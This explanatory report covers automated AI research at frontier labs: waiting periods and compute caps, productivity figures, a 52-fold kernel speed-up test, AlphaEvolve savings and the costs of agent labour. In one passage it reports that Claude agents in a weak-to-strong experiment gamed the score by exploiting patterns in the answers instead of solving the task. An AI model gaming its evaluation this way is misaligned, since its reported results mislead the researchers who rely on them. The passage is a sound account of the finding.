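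A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock explain that it still adds a delay of only a few months because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. How far behind it is depends on the pace of progress. If AI's research ability doubles every year, a 60-day-old model is about 11% weaker than the newest one. If it doubles every 30 days, the older model has only a quarter of the newest one's ability. A fixed wait therefore slows research most when progress is fastest, which helps explain why the later milestones are delayed more. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

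Amodei called the six-week postponement very substantial (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He meant relative to Anthropic's competitors, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when AI reaches a given level. But Amodei's larger aim was to gain an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would not achieve it.

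All of these figures are forecasts, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without the delay. Lifland describes the results for the 60- to 90-day wait as medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same model, so they would share any mistake in it and don't independently confirm Lifland's. If a new base model allowed much larger gains from post-training, for example, six weeks without one would slow progress more than forecast.

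The estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait also assume a stricter rule than the one Amodei described. Lifland applied the wait to every small improvement from January 2027, while Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A lab could try to stay below that threshold by advancing in many small steps. annawang would prevent this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait. An auditor would receive a digital fingerprint of the new version's weights at the start of the wait, so the lab could not change the model afterwards.

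Restricting compute may delay AI more than waiting does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In the paper's example of how a lab now divides its compute, that research takes 64%. The cap would leave the lab with less than a quarter of the chips it now uses for experiments and training, so better AI researchers could not continue at nearly full speed with the previous model. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) would ideally combine the two measures, using the cap to slow research immediately and the wait for its longer-term effect.

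## What automated research inside the labs has shown

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research start from an estimate of how much it helps now. The labs have begun to publish records, mostly of how much code AI writes and how long AI agents run. The self-improvement loop depends on whether the automated work made the next model cheaper or better and how much compute that work took, which are harder to record.

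### Code and productivity at Anthropic

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published internal company data in *When AI builds itself*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is conservative because it excludes lines of uncertain origin and lines generated automatically by other software from Claude's share. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

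The institute itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also goes into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to make them.

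Staff estimates are lower. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, gave "little evidence about the level of overall risk" because of the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. The March poll asked about a stronger model, but it also relied on people's guesses about their own output.

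Even a true fourfold gain would not make software progress four times as fast. In the earlier formula for research labour and experiment compute, with equal weights and a fixed number of chips, four times the labour makes progress 1.6 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and twice as fast if σ is 1. Code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude now reads proposed changes first. Anthropic tested this automated review on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

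### The 52-fold speed-up

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

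The multiple depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns in a footnote that it "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". A frontier run that already uses 35% of its chips' peak speed could become at most 2.9 times as fast through better use of the same chips, far short of 52 times. The comparison with people also covers only part of a working day, and Anthropic gives no figure for what a team could achieve in a month or for the compute that the attempts used.

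The test is better evidence of how quickly models have improved at work with a fixed goal and an instant score. Choosing the goal is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose choice was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

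### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The most complete test of automated research at Anthropic is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of Claude agents a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To simulate this, researchers use a weak model to teach a strong one and measure how much of its ability the strong model retains despite the teacher's mistakes.

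The teacher was an open-weight model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student one with 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would bring the student to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

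Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days. Each could propose ideas, write code and train models in its own isolated computing environment, and the agents shared findings on a forum. After a combined 800 hours, their best method recovered 97%. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* reports a total cost of about $18,000 for the agents' tokens and the model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

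The people and the agents had different tasks and different amounts of time. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could build on that work and look for new ones. People also helped direct the agents' research. When Wen and colleagues assigned each agent a different line of research, the agents improved faster and reached a higher final score. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few approaches.

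Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One, which recovered 68%, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. But the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one. On coding questions, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be wrong. The researchers therefore kept those two datasets for checking whether methods carried over. Restricting how often an agent could submit answers for scoring stopped the gaming only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

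The best method partly carried over to the new datasets. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The 47% was still double the best human result. A second method worked in mathematics but failed in coding.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are probably wrong and retrains the student on corrected ones. It had recovered 78% of the gap in the small models, but it raised Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect they applied it badly, because they asked the model to choose between two answers in one word, without room to reason first. They also didn't try the method that had recovered 97% of the gap, so the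 trial doesn't rule out that something the agents found would work at that scale.

The experiment shows that $18,000 can buy a great deal of progress on a problem that can be scored automatically and studied on small models. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could learn from many of them. The experiment did not improve a production model. The difficulty of transferring results from small models to large ones, which human researchers also face, became the main obstacle at the point where the method would have become useful.

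### Savings in a real training run

An older system did make its successor cheaper to train. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by trial and selection, using the company's Gemini models to write the changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each new version. The system picks earlier programs from a database, uses a language model to modify them, then compiles and scores the results. It adds only the best correct versions to the database. It can also evolve several populations of programs separately to avoid settling too early on one kind of solution.

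DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one of the basic calculations in training Gemini. The new version was 23% faster, and DeepMind reported that this reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. The two percentages imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. On the $800 million run in the earlier example, a 1% saving is worth $8 million. If methods improve threefold a year, the field makes a gain of that size about every three days.

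AlphaEvolve also saved compute outside training. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which DeepMind said recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. At Google's size that is a lot of capacity, but such a gain can't be repeated many times. In both cases, an automatic score matched what Google wanted, and ideas could be checked without training a large model.

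Neither *When AI builds itself* nor OpenAI's later account of its own research gives a comparable saving for a frontier training run of 2026. The closest example is an incident at Anthropic, where a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a short description of the problem. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days. Anthropic does not estimate the money saved, but if a fault idled the 200,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, fixing it two days sooner would save more than AlphaEvolve's 1%. Labs may already be saving a good deal of otherwise wasted time this way, without improving the training method itself.

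### What the AI labour costs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives the most detail about how much AI a lab's researchers use. At the start of the year, the median researcher by usage made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher's daily use was worth more than $600 at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940 a day, with at least $700 of that coming from the heaviest tenth of users.

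Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the research staff's total working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, roughly equivalent to one agent running day and night for every researcher at work. An hour of agent running time does not necessarily produce as much as an hour of a researcher's work.

Epoch AI found in October that this spending had recently been doubling about every month, but the growth was uneven. By Willison's description of OpenAI's chart, it rose from about $50 a day in April to $150 in June, stayed near that level into July, then climbed steeply to $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, much of the growth came with one new model. A monthly doubling can't last, since after another year the median researcher would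 be spending about $2.5 million a day.

Anthropic's use has grown at a similar rate. According to the company's October prospectus, cited in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026), its internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. In April the monthly value of this use passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares.

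Neely stresses that these are notional values, not money the company paid out. The company's own use may cost it about 15% of the list price, the share of revenue it spends on serving customers. Even at that rate, the total cost depends on when use grew. Suppose the April staff bill was $200 million, a little under the $240 million a month implied by Epoch AI's estimate of staff and other costs in 2025. If internal use doubled every month after April, it cost nearly $1 billion in September, more than a quarter of the average monthly compute bill that quarter. If most of the growth came earlier, and use in April was already 100 times its January level, it cost only about $75 million in September, or 2% of that compute bill.

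The cost of serving a model may also understate the cost of the research. While Anthropic was short of capacity, a chip running Claude for a researcher could not serve a customer who would have paid the list price, so the lost revenue was part of the research cost.

The labs evidently think automated research is worthwhile, but the published results give little evidence of what it yields. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The company also had far more compute than a year earlier, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. It expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of activity suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It also says compute may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear.

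In August, new security restrictions on the company's Astra model cut the compute going to reinforcement learning on models of that class by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, which shows how much demand there already is for chips inside the company. Additional experiments designed by agents have to compete with that demand.

### Whether AI labour favours rich labs

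If labs can automate research by running models on chips, the labs with the most chips may pull further ahead. Mink argues this from OpenAI's figures in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, citing large inference budgets and early access to new models. Rivals that want the same help have to wait for a model's release and then pay the list price.

A rough calculation shows what that would mean for a follower with 200 researchers who each work 250 days a year. The table compares the cost with MiniMax's and Z.ai's yearly research compute of $141 million and $216 million, which has probably grown since. The last column assumes an open model at 30% of the list price, the discount that Mozilla found for one close to Claude Fable 5:

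| Use per researcher per day | Yearly cost at list price | Share of MiniMax's research compute | Share of Z.ai's | Yearly cost with an open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 (OpenAI's median) | $30 million | 21% | 14% | $9 million |
| $940 (OpenAI's lowest possible average) | $47 million | 33% | 22% | $14 million |
| $7,000 (OpenAI's 90th percentile) | $350 million | 248% | 162% | $105 million |

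Followers of this size could pay for the median researcher's level of use. At list prices, matching the use of OpenAI's heaviest users for every researcher would cost more than either company's whole research budget. Open models are cheaper, but they are some months behind, which matters if new models bring the largest gains in research. Anthropic also bans rivals from distilling its models, so a follower can't use everything it pays for.

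Automation also helps labs with less money, because it makes entry cheaper for work that agents can do on small models. An agent-hour in the weak-to-strong experiment cost $22, including the training of models, while a junior researcher earning $350,000 a year at a leading American lab costs about $175 an hour. A lab that can't outbid OpenAI for people can rent a team of agents by the hour. The whole experiment cost less than three days of agent use by a 90th-percentile OpenAI researcher.

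A lab still has to test the agents' ideas at larger sizes, and most of the difference between labs comes from this step. Budgets for these tests differ far more than salaries do, with OpenAI's about fifteen times those of MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Cheap agents give both sides more ideas, but the richer lab can test more of them. In Anthropic's scenario of full automation, the pace of progress depends entirely on the supply of compute and on efficiency gains. Present evidence suggests that AI labour favours the labs with more compute, but the size of the advantage is unclear because nobody has measured what AI labour adds to a frontier model.

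杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports a concern that faster research will make inference cheaper and push prices down, so that the labs fail to keep the value they create. They would then need ever-increasing usage to maintain their revenue.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic amended its prospectus to warn that, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as quoted by Rijo. The definition comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the company's approach to the risks of its models. According to 杨, Anthropic had not found that any current model crossed the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

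The 2025 version of the policy quantified a similar threshold. It described dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, and roughly equated this with a thousandfold rise in effective compute within a year. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would come close to doubling the pace of software progress if labour could easily replace compute. On that estimate, the warning is plausible, because Anthropic's models have improved since March. But Anthropic thinks the fourfold figure is too high, and effective compute also includes physical compute, whose growth coding agents do not speed up.

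The sentence in Anthropic's prospectus shows that people inside the company take the possibility seriously enough to put it in a legal document, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. It is a forecast based on models that outsiders can't test and estimates that Anthropic has not published. A company selling shares also has a reason to mention a risk early, since it can be sued for leaving one out, and investors may take the same sentence as a sign of technical strength.

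The other published evidence points to a smaller effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though Anthropic's threshold doesn't require that. OpenAI claims less than Anthropic. It said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

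OpenAI's records also show that the agents still need direction from people. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Research can become much faster even if AI doesn't work alone, but its pace is then limited by the time people have to choose directions and check results.

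According to 杨's summary of the amended filing, Anthropic says it has no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes possible. It also says it is considering changes to its policy to keep humans in control.
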